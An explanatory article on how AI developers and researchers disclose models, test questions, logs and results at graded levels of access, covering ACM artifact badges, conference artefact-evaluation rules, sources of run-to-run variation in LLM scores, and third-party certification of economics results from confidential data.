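# Graded disclosure of AI models and evaluation results without full public release

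## What can be disclosed, to whom, and how it can be checked

Graded disclosure means deciding, for each piece of evidence behind a claim about an artificial intelligence (AI) model, how widely to share it. Developers publish many such claims, for example that a model solves 70 per cent of a set of programming tasks, or that it gives no useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The evidence often stays inside the company. Under graded disclosure, a developer can put its test questions online, black out part of a risk report, show its logs to named reviewers under a confidentiality agreement and keep the model on its own servers. Outsiders can then check only some of the evidence, and how far they should believe the claim depends on which parts they can check.

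Computing conferences have long let reviewers inspect software that the public cannot download, and economics journals check results based on confidential wage and company records. AI developers, regulators and outside testers now use similar arrangements.

### The artefacts behind a result

The Association for Computing Machinery's rules, *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), define an artefact as a digital object that researchers made for a study or that the experiment produced. At least seven artefacts contribute to a test score for a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or word fragment) at a time.

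| Artefact | What an outsider cannot check without it |
|---|---|
| Model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) | How the model behaves without the developer's filters and server software around it |
| Training data | Whether the model had already seen the test questions, or close copies |
| Test questions | Whether they are correct, hard enough and relevant to the claim |
| Grading rules (answer key, scoring guide, instructions to a human or AI judge) | Whether an answer that counted as right, or as harmless, deserved it |
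| Prompts, tools and settings | Whether the set-up helped the model, hampered it or let it look up answers |
| Logs of each attempt | How the model reached its answers, and whether the developer dropped failed runs |
| Exact model version | Whether the model in the test is the one on sale |

Tools and settings can change a score as much as a new model does. Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, reran a public set of programming tasks after hiding each project's history and cutting off most internet access, since a model might find the finished fix in either place. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max scored 9.1 points lower than in the standard set-up, and the older Opus 4.6 scored less than one point lower. Cursor has its own benchmark to promote. Still, readers could not have inferred this difference from the original scores alone, but could have looked for it if they had the logs.

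The number of questions behind a published score can be unclear. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own model tests, reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding test SWE-bench Verified on its models o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. A score of 70 per cent on those 477 would be 66.8 per cent on all 500 if the model had failed the other 23, and 71.4 per cent if it had solved them. It can also be unclear which model a score belongs to. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results and found the labels "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", which may or may not refer to the same model.

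*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) sets out which artefacts a reader needs to check different safety claims. To check a claim that a model refuses 94 per cent of harmful prompts, a reader needs the prompts, the judge's instructions, the scoring guide and the version identifier. To check a claim that outside experts found no dangerous help with weapons, a reader needs the experts' protocol and the threshold for "dangerous", with the reasoning behind it. Developers almost never publish either, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues, though this is a judgement in a position paper, not a count.

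### Availability and validation

Every arrangement for sharing such files can be described on two scales, availability and validation, which people often confuse. Availability is who can obtain or inspect an artefact, and on what conditions. Its levels, from most to least open, are public, redacted (public, with some passages removed and the gaps marked), controlled access (approved people only, on agreed terms) and withheld. Validation is what someone other than the author has checked. At the lowest level, no one else has checked anything. At successively higher levels, a checker has confirmed that the artefact exists, that it runs, that it gives the reported result, and that the result supports the claim.

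In an invented example, outsiders check a secret test more thoroughly than a public one. Company A posts a 2,000-question chemistry test on its website, with its model's score. Nobody downloads the file, so nobody notices that 300 answers in the key are wrong. Company B never publishes its test, but it invites two university chemists to its offices for a week. They read every question, rerun the test and get a score within a point of the company's. They then announce that the result supports a claim about undergraduate chemistry and nothing beyond that. Their work covers every level of checking on the scale.

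ACM awards papers separate badges for availability and evaluation, so reviewers may audit an artefact that the public never sees, and authors may get the availability badge for files that nobody has evaluated. Availability and evaluation do influence each other, however. In *Reproducibility and Transparency versus Privacy and Confidentiality*, Vilhuber (2023) draws on his work as data editor of the American Economic Association, where he checks the data and code behind papers before publication. He compares openness to the threat of a new competitor entering a market. An author who knows that somebody else could run the same code on the same data has a reason to be careful, even if nobody does. He suggests that one independent researcher with access may be enough to have this effect, but offers this only as a hypothesis.

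Vilhuber also thinks "public" and "confidential" are rough labels for points on a continuous scale, which is how many people can access the data given enough time. In October 2021, 1,042 researchers were working with US Census Bureau data in secure federal centres, while only a handful had ever used eBay's transaction records. Both count as controlled access, but far more people could find a mistake in the census work.

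The last step on the validation scale, which readers most easily take for granted, is judging whether a result shows that a model is safe enough to release. If a second team reruns the refusal test and again finds that the model refuses 94 per cent of harmful prompts, it has confirmed the refusal rate but not that the model is safe enough. That depends on what the other 6 per cent contain and how closely the prompts resemble real attacks.

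### Reproduce and replicate

A team reproduces another team's result by obtaining it again with the original team's artefacts, and replicates it by obtaining it with artefacts made independently. For example, a team that reruns a company's chemistry test on the company's model and gets the same finding has reproduced it, but if the team writes its own chemistry test, the same finding is a replication.

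ACM swapped its meanings of "replication" and "reproduction" in 2020 because other sciences used the words the other way round (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). Badges issued up to 14 May 2020 keep the old meanings, and ACM did not alter the documents that carry them. The label "Results Replicated" on a 2019 paper therefore means that the check used the author's files, which ACM would now call reproduction.

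Secrecy hinders reproduction more than replication. Vilhuber observes that other teams can often replicate a finding on different confidential data, even when they can never see the original data. This option is more limited for AI models, because an independent test still needs access to the same model.

### Why the same model gives different results

For either word to apply, ACM asks that results agree within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment, not that the numbers be identical. Language models need a wide tolerance.

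A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, but the same question often still produces different answers because computers round numbers. On an ordinary computer, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ gives 0 if the addition is done first and 0.1 if the subtraction is done first. The order of additions inside a model therefore changes the last digits of its probabilities.

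*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces changes in the order of additions mainly to how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, whose size depends on traffic, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The paper reports that the same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on one chip, gives exactly the same bits, as evidence against the unpredictable timing of parallel processors, which many engineers had blamed. Programmers can write the software so that batch size has no effect, though it then runs somewhat slower. Only whoever runs the server can install that software, so a customer who tests a model over the internet can't make this change.

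Evaluation results can vary even when the checker has full access to the weights. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four openly downloadable models at temperature zero on twelve set-ups, combining two types of chip, two chip counts and three batch sizes. With the usual 16-bit numbers, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve set-ups. On the larger MATH500 set, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost vanished. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent on one set-up, but on another "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64, and the two answers diverged from that word on. Consistent with this, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that rounding barely affects probabilities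 near 0 or 1 and matters most for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

The differences grow when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, at two temperatures and with two sets of supporting software. Scores from single runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not help. An outsider who gets 31 per cent where the developer reported 33 has therefore not shown that the developer's figure is wrong. Hardware limits add further error. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the largest and smallest allocations of computing resources.

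Randomness also gives developers a choice of what to report. Suppose an agent solves a task in *c* of *m* runs, and write C(*m*, *k*) for the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *m*. Then

- pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, is 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*);
- pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* succeed, is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*).

An agent that succeeds in six runs out of ten scores 60 per cent on a single try, 100 per cent on pass@5 (at least one of five runs succeeds) and 2.4 per cent on pass^5 (all five succeed). Averaged over all tasks, one agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested scored 34.4, 52.9 and 15.5 per cent on these measures. A reader who sees only one figure needs to know which measure it is and how many runs it is based on. A score from the best single run is even less reliable. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work on business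 software, two models tied at 0.80 on one task, but one of them could not repeat that score.

Test results can also change because the model has been updated, and more runs will not average out that change. A test in June may be run on a different model from the one that had the same name in January. At least six of the thirteen companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) disclose no protocol for numbering and retiring versions.

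### Reasons for withholding

The most obvious reason to withhold an artefact is that it could be misused. A detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may also help someone build one. But if the test is withheld, readers cannot tell whether it was hard or how close the model came to the limit. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose letting confidential reviewers inspect the artefact. Where even that is too dangerous, they propose that authors weaken the claim to fit the evidence others can inspect.

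Another reason test-makers hide questions is that questions on the internet can end up in training data, and a model may then score well from memory. Hiding them reduces this risk, but it also means fewer people can find the faulty ones. Outsiders still can't check for overlap themselves, because only the developer can search its training data.

Companies protect trade secrets, above all their data and the scale of their computing. Wan and colleagues add that copyright suits discourage firms from describing their training data, and that plaintiffs can use a published risk as evidence. When a company withholds something, readers cannot tell whether it is valuable or embarrassing. Wan and colleagues doubt that commercial pressure fully explains the secrecy, because IBM disclosed every item they asked for about data, computing and other inputs. The comparison is a little unfair, because IBM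 put the cost of its model at about $10 million, and a company that has spent far more has more to protect.

Privacy concerns are greatest for logs and user data. Vilhuber argues that each new use of a dataset takes away some of the privacy of the people in it, even when the data is shared carefully. But without these records, outsiders know how a model performed in tests and little about how it behaves with actual users.

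Security can be a reason to withhold details of unrepaired weaknesses and of the defences around the weights. If a company withholds these details, the reader must take its word that the defences work. How much secrecy security requires is debatable, since eight of the thirteen companies in the index described their measures against theft of the weights. Anthropic and Google were among them, although both had cited security as a reason for not disclosing other things.

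### How much companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has measured disclosure since 2023. It covers foundation models, which are large models that serve many purposes. The third and latest edition appeared in December 2025 and has 100 indicators, each worth one point: 34 on the inputs to a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use. A company earns the point for a reproducible capability test only if it releases both code and prompts.

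Seven companies described their own practices and the researchers compiled reports on six more. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 89.4 per cent of them. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised scores by 9.71 points on average. The final mean was 40.69 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. The results on testing are lopsided:

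| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce those tests | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, at the model's release | 4 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce the risk tests | 1 |
| Measured effect of its safeguards | 3 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce the safeguard tests | 0 |

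Capability scores help to sell a model, as Wan and colleagues remark, and risk findings can invite lawsuits.

The mean has fallen from 58 in 2024, but the scores are not directly comparable because the researchers replaced 55 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and scored a different set of companies. Some of the decline is still real. AI21 Labs, one of the most open firms, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that Meta dropped from 60 to 31. The 2025 scores cover the companies' flagship models as of that May, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since overtaken.

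Developers that release a model's weights may still disclose little else about it. The project page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists transparency scores of 32 for DeepSeek and 26 for Alibaba, although both release their weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

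The index measures only whether information is available. It gives a point for disclosing something, and on some items a company can earn that point by stating that it lacks the information and naming who has it. The best figures on validation come from Reuel and colleagues. In their collection, 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs have results from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 cases, though some of that must be ordinary variation between runs, which the threshold does not allow for. Few of these disagreements are easy to settle, because 96.5 per cent of the results lack at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. For the 180 pairs that both the developer and an outsider reported, outsiders supplied an average of 16.6 per cent of those settings and developers supplied none.

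## ACM artifact badges and other badges for papers and models

Many computing conferences now ask authors for the files and settings behind a paper. A committee of volunteers tries to run them, and if it succeeds, the publisher prints a badge on the paper's first page. *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys* (D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues, 2025) traces the first such committee to ESEC/FSE, a software engineering conference, in 2011. ACM later wrote badge definitions that many conferences use or adapt.

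### The three families of badges

ACM has five badges in three families. The current definitions date from 2020, and ICSE 2027, a software engineering conference, uses them in its *Call for Artifacts Submissions*.

| Badge | What a paper needs to earn it |
|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The authors have put relevant files in a public archive with a plan for permanent access, and the paper links to them |
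| Artifacts Evaluated: Functional | Reviewers find that the files are documented, consistent with the paper, complete and able to run |
| Artifacts Evaluated: Reusable | The files meet the Functional standard, and their documentation and structure make it easy for others to adapt them |
| Results Validated: Reproduced | Another team has obtained the main results, partly with the authors' files |
| Results Validated: Replicated | Another team has obtained the main results without the authors' files |

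For the Functional badge, authors must supply an inventory of the files and enough instructions to run them. The files must help produce the paper's main results and should include, as far as possible, every component the paper relies on. The scripts must run and the data must open. ACM also asks for "appropriate evidence of verification and validation" but doesn't explain what would count.

The three families are independent, so a paper can carry badges from any combination of them. The numbers behind a single graph are enough for the Available badge. ETAPS, a group of European software conferences that follows ACM's criteria, notes that files can qualify even if they partly contradict the paper.

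Reviewers can award an Evaluated badge to files that stay private, which is what matters most for unpublished work. Authors may also leave proprietary parts out of the package. If the rest won't run without those parts, the authors must document this and explain how to obtain them. They should also supply substitutes for proprietary data so that reviewers can see the analysis work. The badge is the same whether the reviewer used the private file or only a substitute.

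The US National Information Standards Organization (NISO), whose advice led ACM to swap the terms "reproduced" and "replicated", published its own badge definitions in 2021. It defines one badge for files in a public archive, one for reviewed files, and one each for reproduced and replicated results. NISO lets the issuer of the badge set the criteria for review.

### A proprietary model under ACM's rules

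Suppose a company trains a model called Corvid to find security flaws in software. Its paper reports that Corvid found 248 of 400 planted flaws, or 62 per cent. The company publishes the 400 test programs and the grading script. It keeps the weights and training data secret, but offers reviewers an account on its server.

The paper can earn the Artifacts Available badge for the programs and the script even if Corvid isn't available, because ACM doesn't require files under this badge to be complete. A reader who sees the badge might still suppose that Corvid is available too.

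The paper can also earn the Functional badge in either of two ways. Reviewers could send the programs to Corvid through the account and check that the script grades its answers. Or the company could leave Corvid out, document the omission and supply a file of saved answers. The script would then run and print 62 per cent, but the reviewers would learn only that it grades and counts correctly. ACM mentions stand-ins for data but not for models, so the committee would have to decide whether saved answers are enough.

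Whether the paper can earn the Reusable badge depends on what the committee treats as the artefact. Other researchers could adapt a well-documented set of test programs to another model, but they couldn't adapt Corvid.

For Results Reproduced, someone outside the company has to run Corvid itself and get roughly 62 per cent. Saved answers aren't enough for this, but the server account might be. Some conferences award this badge at the end of their own evaluation, while ICSE asks for a separate peer-reviewed publication that reports the reproduction.

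It is doubtful that the paper could earn the Results Replicated badge. A university team could write its own 400 programs, but ACM asks for artefacts that the second team developed completely independently, and the team would still be testing the company's model. If the paper's claim were about a training method, another team could replicate it on its own model without seeing Corvid. ETAPS also points out that an ordinary artefact evaluation can't lead to this badge, because the reviewers work with the authors' files.

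### How a committee evaluates an artefact

EuroSys, a conference on computer systems, has evaluated artefacts since 2021. D'Elia and colleagues chaired the process in its first five years. The committee, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers who volunteer, had 98 members in 2025. About three people review each artefact, and each reviewer generally takes one to three.

1. Authors apply once the conference has accepted their paper, and name the badges they want. With the files they send an appendix that lists the hardware and software required, the paper's main claims, and the experiments that support them.
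2. In a trial run, called "kick the tires", reviewers check that they can open the package, reach any special machines and find the instructions they need. Recent editions have allowed between 3 and 14 days for this.
3. Reviewers run the experiments and compare the results with those in the paper. Authors see each review as soon as the reviewer submits it. They can discuss problems with the anonymous reviewers, repair the files and ask for another look.
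4. The reviewers agree on the badges, and the authors upload the final files to a permanent archive.

Authors can repair their code during review, so the code that earns the badge may differ from the code that produced the paper's numbers. D'Elia and colleagues also saw several authors accidentally delete important scripts or data while tidying up for the last upload, which careful reviewers noticed. Reviewers now have less time, as the period from artefact submission to decision shrank from 60 days in 2021 to 20 in the autumn round of 2025.

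If an artefact needs unusual hardware, reviewers can use academic computing clouds or connect to the authors' machines over an anonymised link. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) has a similar arrangement. Its *Artifact Evaluation Process* for 2026 calls for experiments that take at most a day and run on a public research cloud. If that is impossible, authors must explain why and give reviewers anonymous access to the special hardware. They may not track visitors to the artefact's website, since that could identify the reviewers.

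Remote access suits a model like Corvid because the weights never leave the company. But the authors control the system that the reviewers are testing, and D'Elia and colleagues say this raises doubts about objectivity. Corvid's reviewers would see only the server's answers, so they couldn't tell whether those came from the model in the paper, came from a different model, or had been stored in advance. Some institutions also forbid outsiders to connect to their machines.

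ACM doesn't specify how close a result must be to the original, so reviewers have to decide. Guidance on the secartifacts website for PETS 2026, a privacy conference, suggests that a number within 5 per cent of the paper's value generally counts as reproduced. Where that isn't practical, it says reviewers should consider whether their results agree qualitatively with the claim. The 5 per cent margin is strict for AI agents. A rerun of an agent reported to score 33 per cent would have to come within about 1.7 percentage points, and the runs that Bjarnason and colleagues compared often varied by more than that.

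### Rules at USENIX Security and IEEE S&P

Two leading security conferences are stricter than ACM, in different ways. USENIX Security requires authors to publish what they can. For the 2026 edition, it accepted papers only on condition that a check confirmed their artefacts were available. Authors who wanted an exemption had to justify it at submission, for instance by citing a licence, a non-disclosure agreement, confidential interviews or attack code for an unpatched flaw. If the reviewers disagreed, the authors had to make the artefacts available or the paper would not be accepted. An exemption for one file did not cover the rest, so authors with a secret dataset still had to publish their code.

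USENIX recommended that authors put sensitive files in a permanent archive that lets them decide who may download the files. Authors who restricted access to non-sensitive files would lose their acceptance. Proprietary files could still earn the Functional and Reproduced badges, which remained optional.

The preliminary call for the 2027 edition lets the reviewers who judge a paper also examine its artefacts, which they don't do at EuroSys. USENIX wants the artefacts within three days of the paper deadline, and authors can't change them after that. It asks authors to submit even files that will never be public, if at all possible, and to list these in an appendix on open science. Only the reviewers assigned to the paper may see them.

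IEEE S&P has kept artefact evaluation optional but has become less willing to evaluate proprietary artefacts. In 2026, authors could show reviewers proprietary models, data and code, provided they later released meaningful parts. The committee could refuse the badges if the public version meant little on its own. For 2027, it will not evaluate proprietary artefacts that authors never intend to release. It still accepts delayed release, for example of attack code under embargo.

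At USENIX Security, the company behind Corvid would have to publish its programs and script and persuade the reviewers that it has good reason to withhold the weights. It could then seek the Functional and Reproduced badges through the server account. At IEEE S&P in 2027, the committee would refuse to evaluate Corvid, though it could presumably still evaluate the public files. The IEEE rule saves volunteers from checking material that readers will never see, and it prevents a badge from depending on something that only two reviewers have inspected. But if the company will never release the model, the rule also removes what may be the only outside check on it.

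D'Elia and colleagues would like evaluation to become compulsory eventually, with an opt-out for papers that have industry authors or partners. Companies' papers often rest on systems they can't share for privacy or business reasons, and conferences want to keep receiving those papers. But the opt-out would exempt much of the work that is hardest for outsiders to check.

### How badged artefacts have fared

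Over five years EuroSys accepted 293 papers, and the authors of 165 of them submitted artefacts.

| EuroSys, 2021–2025 | Papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 293 | 100% |
| Submitted artefacts | 165 | 56% |
| Artifacts Available | 161 | 55% |
| Artifacts Evaluated: Functional | 136 | 46% |
| Results Validated: Reproduced | 75 | 26% |

Three-quarters of the papers lack the Reproduced badge, but most of these never applied for it, so the missing badge does not show that they failed to reproduce. The yearly success rates imply about 110 applications, of which roughly two-thirds succeeded. The success rate fell from 77 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2023, which the chairs blame on overlong experiments, scarce hardware and badly packaged files. Authors who expect trouble may be less likely to apply, so these rates may not hold for papers that were not submitted for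 the badge.

When D'Elia and colleagues checked in March 2025, all but two of the Available artefacts were still online. One of the missing two had been in Zenodo, an archive that many conferences recommend as permanent, until its uploader asked for its removal.

Many artefacts are hard to use even when they are still online. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tested 97 artefacts from two security conferences, PETS and ACSAC, some from 2020 and the rest from a recent year. All had badges showing that reviewers had once reproduced key results. The team followed the published instructions without contacting the artefacts' authors, looked for fixes with web searches and AI tools, and generally stopped after an hour.

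Twelve artefacts were missing or lacked essential parts. Another 23 needed hardware or software that the team did not assume a typical researcher would have. Of the remaining 62, the team got 43 running within the hour, and 23 of those took less than ten minutes of active work. The success rate was 44 per cent of all 97 artefacts, or 69 per cent of the 62 that the team could reasonably try. It would probably have been higher with more time or the original authors' help. Ballon reports in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* that three artefacts that had worked during evaluation were unusable four months later. The study measured how easily others could reuse the files, not whether the papers' claims were valid.

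Papers that use commercial AI models have a further problem because the owner can withdraw the model. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 18 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences. All used OpenAI's models and came with files that looked complete, but only five had files complete enough to run. The team repeated experiments from each of the five up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per paper, and reproduced two papers in part and none in full. At least four of the 18 relied on a model no longer available.

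One of the five papers, which had an Evaluated badge, reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9 per cent of a set of Python programs into other languages. Angermeir and colleagues reran the experiment 15 times and never got more than 56 per cent. The paper did not name the exact version of GPT-4, so the team may have tested a different one.

About a year after the conferences, Angermeir and colleagues also found that eight of the 15 or 16 papers with the Reusable badge (their figures for the total vary) did not meet its requirements. They could not tell whether the reviewers had been lenient or the files had decayed, but a preliminary look suggested that most of the files had not changed since 2024. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a wider review of such research, found badges on 63 papers (9.8 per cent) and reproducibility problems among those as well.

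Evidence on whether evaluation committees help is mixed. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) cites a study that linked the Available badge with files staying online longer. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, cite a study by Olszewski and colleagues of nearly 750 machine learning papers at four security conferences. In that study, 40 per cent of the papers came with artefacts, and 44 per cent of those artefacts ran. Introducing evaluation committees did not improve either percentage by a statistically significant amount.

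### What a badge does not show

Reviewers can award a Reproduced badge without checking every result. At EuroSys they usually rerun only some of the paper's experiments, and they may run a smaller version of an experiment that would otherwise take too long. The authors draw up the list of claims, and committee members have several times asked why a part they thought important was missing. The chairs found these complaints hard to judge because they did not know the papers in depth and the papers' own reviewers took no part in the artefact evaluation.

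Keita and Homan point out that the Functional and Reusable badges show that code can produce results, but not that it produced the numbers in the paper. An author could submit working code and report figures from a different, more favourable run. Keita and Homan have an interest in this argument because they are promoting their own software for signing records of experiments, but ACM's definitions support their point. A Reproduced badge is better evidence because someone else has obtained similar numbers, at least for the experiments they reran.

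The same badge can also stand for different amounts of work. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026) criticises ACM's criteria for describing what each badge represents without telling reviewers how to verify it. ACM's Functional badge calls for complete files, for instance, but EuroSys and many other conferences require only a minimal example that runs. EuroSys gives authors and reviewers checklists to make its decisions more consistent, but other conferences don't have to follow them.

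The badges also don't show that the paper's conclusion follows from its results. Suppose the Corvid paper concludes that companies no longer need human security testers. An artefact committee could rerun all 400 programs, get 62 per cent and award the Reproduced badge. It would not have asked whether planted flaws are easier to find than real ones, how many false alarms Corvid raised, or how much damage the other 38 per cent could do. ACM does require that any differences between the original and repeated results leave the main claims unchanged, but a claim that was too strong for the original results can still meet that requirement.

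Readers can't tell from the badges what the authors withheld, either. Corvid's paper could carry an Available badge for the test programs and a Functional badge for a server that only the reviewers used, and a reader might assume that both badges referred to the same files. ACM recommends linking each badge to a brief explanation of the review process, mainly because procedures differ between conferences. The explanation would be more useful if it also listed which files the reviewers saw and which were stand-ins. Some researchers have proposed separate disclosure labels for AI safety papers.

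### Badges for AI models

In 2022 NAACL, a conference on language processing, tried offering an Open-Source Code badge for a link to code and a Trained Model badge for a link to a model. Organisers checked that the links worked and looked at details such as file size, but they did not run anything.

Authors could earn the third badge, Reproducible Results, while keeping their model secret. They packed the model into a container, which bundles a program with the software it needs to run, and sent it to the conference's server. The server ran it and compared the output with a result the authors had chosen from their paper. The organisers promised to delete everything afterwards and publish none of it. The procedure resembled the certification of economics results from confidential data, in which a third party reruns the analysis and reports whether the results match.

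This was stronger than access to the authors' server because the conference controlled the machine. But the organisers planned to automate much of the process, and a container that just printed stored answers could have passed unless someone inspected it. Companies would also have had to trust a conference with their weights, which is a lot to ask for a valuable commercial model. The scheme did not become general practice. Three years later, D'Elia and colleagues wrote that machine learning conferences had no artefact evaluation and relied on other efforts, such as the ML Reproducibility Challenge, in which volunteers try to repeat published work.

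The Model Openness Framework, which White, Haddad and colleagues published in 2024, grades models by how much their developers release under open licences. It has three classes:

- Class III, Open Model, requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation.
- Class II, Open Tooling, adds the code for training, testing and running the model.
- Class I, Open Science, adds the training data and a research paper, among other things.

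The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, adopted the framework and built the Model Openness Tool, a website that displays the ratings. The ratings depend largely on developers describing their own releases honestly, and a rating does not mean that anyone has rerun the model's tests.

The framework does not count controlled access toward a model's class. Corvid falls below Class III because its weights are secret, and it would stay there even if the company let fifty outside experts examine them under a confidentiality agreement. A model with public weights and the required documents can reach Class III even if nobody has checked its reported scores.

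## Certifying results from confidential data: cascad and the American Economic Association

Economists often study tax returns, wage records and company accounts that they are not allowed to publish. Readers of the resulting papers can usually download the code but not the data. To check such papers, cascad in France and the American Economic Association have a third party rerun the author's code on the real data and report whether it reproduces the published numbers. A computer science paper that passes the same test earns a "Results Reproduced" badge, but economists have also worked out how to run the test on legally protected data.

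### How cascad certifies a result

France keeps much of its confidential data at the Centre d'accès sécurisé aux données (CASD), a secure data centre that the national statistics institute created in 2010. *Données sensibles pour la recherche scientifique*, by CASD's director (Gadouche, 2025), counts 655 data sources and 1,956 active user accounts, and lists tax, health and criminal records among the holdings. Researchers work on CASD's servers through a secure terminal in their own office and never receive a copy of the data. CASD checks that their results identify nobody before releasing them. *Rapport d'activité 2024* (Silberman) reports that staff checked about 5,700 such releases by hand that year.

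The checking is the job of the Certification Agency for Scientific Code and Data (cascad), a non-profit laboratory that two academics, Christophe Pérignon and Christophe Hurlin, founded in 2019. CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* and Pérignon (2024), in *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility*, describe the procedure:

1. The researcher sends cascad the paper, the code and a file that names the datasets, the software and the exact versions. Variables must have the same names in the code as in the paper, or the researcher must supply a glossary.
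2. The guardians of the data give permission. For most official statistics this means the Comité du secret statistique, a committee on statistical confidentiality, which also accredits the cascad employee who does the work.
3. CASD sets up a virtual machine, separate from the one the researcher used, and loads it with the code and a copy of the same raw data. The certifier can use it only until the certification ends.
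4. The certifier rebuilds the author's software environment, runs all the code and compares the results with the paper. This covers every number in the tables and the position of every curve and data point in the figures.
5. The certifier writes a report on the steps taken, the problems and any discrepancies, and cascad sends the author a certificate. The code and the paper go into Zenodo, a public archive, unless the author objects.

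According to *Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification*, the partners then seal and archive the whole environment, including the data. If somebody disputes the result later, it can be checked against this archive.

The third step matters most for trust. CASD receives the raw data from the ministry or agency that collected them, so the author cannot alter them on the way. Vilhuber describes a case where this made a difference. A paper on French exports used customs records that its author had obtained privately, and by the time of the check CASD held them too. When cascad ran the code, its extract differed subtly from the author's. The check therefore tested whether the findings held on different data, and the author documented the outcome in an appendix.

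The top grade is RRR, "perfectly reproducible". A public example is cascad's *Reproducibility Certificate* (2021) for "Non-Standard Errors", a finance paper whose data were not confidential. The agency found no major concerns. The accompanying report shows the original and regenerated versions of all 18 tables and five figures, so readers can compare them without running any code.

CASD counts more than 30 certifications since the pilot, though it gives no date for this figure. That is few for a centre that hosted 720 projects in 2024 alone. Certification takes 15 to 30 days, and cascad charges €500. CASD pays for the secure environment the first time a project asks for a certificate and charges €2,000 each time after that. Neither the time nor the price is especially high, but certification is voluntary, and the author decides whether to show the certificate to a journal. Readers can't tell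 whether a paper without a certificate failed the check or never went through it.

### What the AEA requires

The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes the *American Economic Review* and several other journals, checks papers before it accepts them. Vilhuber became its first Data Editor in 2018. The AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA data editing* counts about 2,791 manuscripts and 4,470 reports so far, and about 400 articles a year now. Undergraduates do almost all of the reruns after about 20 hours of training, which suggests the work takes more care than expertise. Vilhuber expects the AEA to cut the budget in the coming years.

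Confidential data do not exempt a paper. Under the February 2026 version of the AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, authors who cannot publish their data must still

- keep the data and code for at least five years after publication;
- give reasonable help to anyone who has questions or tries to replicate the paper;
- publish the code, including the programs that cleaned the raw data;
- name the source of the data publicly, with contact details.

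Authors must also explain how, where and on what terms an independent researcher could get the data, and how much money and time this would take. An offer to supply data "upon request" is generally not acceptable if the authors decide who gets them, because they could turn away the people most likely to find a mistake. Such promises also have a poor record. Pérignon cites studies in economics and finance that could reproduce only 14 to 52 per cent of results. The failures were mostly due to missing code or data, or to bugs in the code. He blames journals that accepted "on request" offers or never checked what authors posted.

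To run the code, the Data Editor's team needs access to the data or help from someone who has it. The AEA Data Editor's *NDAs, DUAs in the verification process* (2023) describes several ways to arrange this. Some authors can add the journal's checker to their confidentiality agreement, as they would a new research assistant. Others can send the team a private copy, which it promises to delete. Sometimes the team logs in to a server already approved to hold the data, as it has at institutions including Harvard Business School and Uppsala University.

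When none of this works, the Data Editor can ask an outsider who already has access to the data. The AEA's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications* calls this person a "third-party replicator", although the task is reproduction. The replicator must have had no part in the research or in the AEA's editorial offices, and must disclose any conflicts of interest. The replicator gets the code from the Data Editor, never directly from the author, and works only from the written instructions. The replicator and the author may communicate only about the steps needed to access the data. The replicator must also report any help received, and needing the author's help to run the code would show that the instructions are incomplete.

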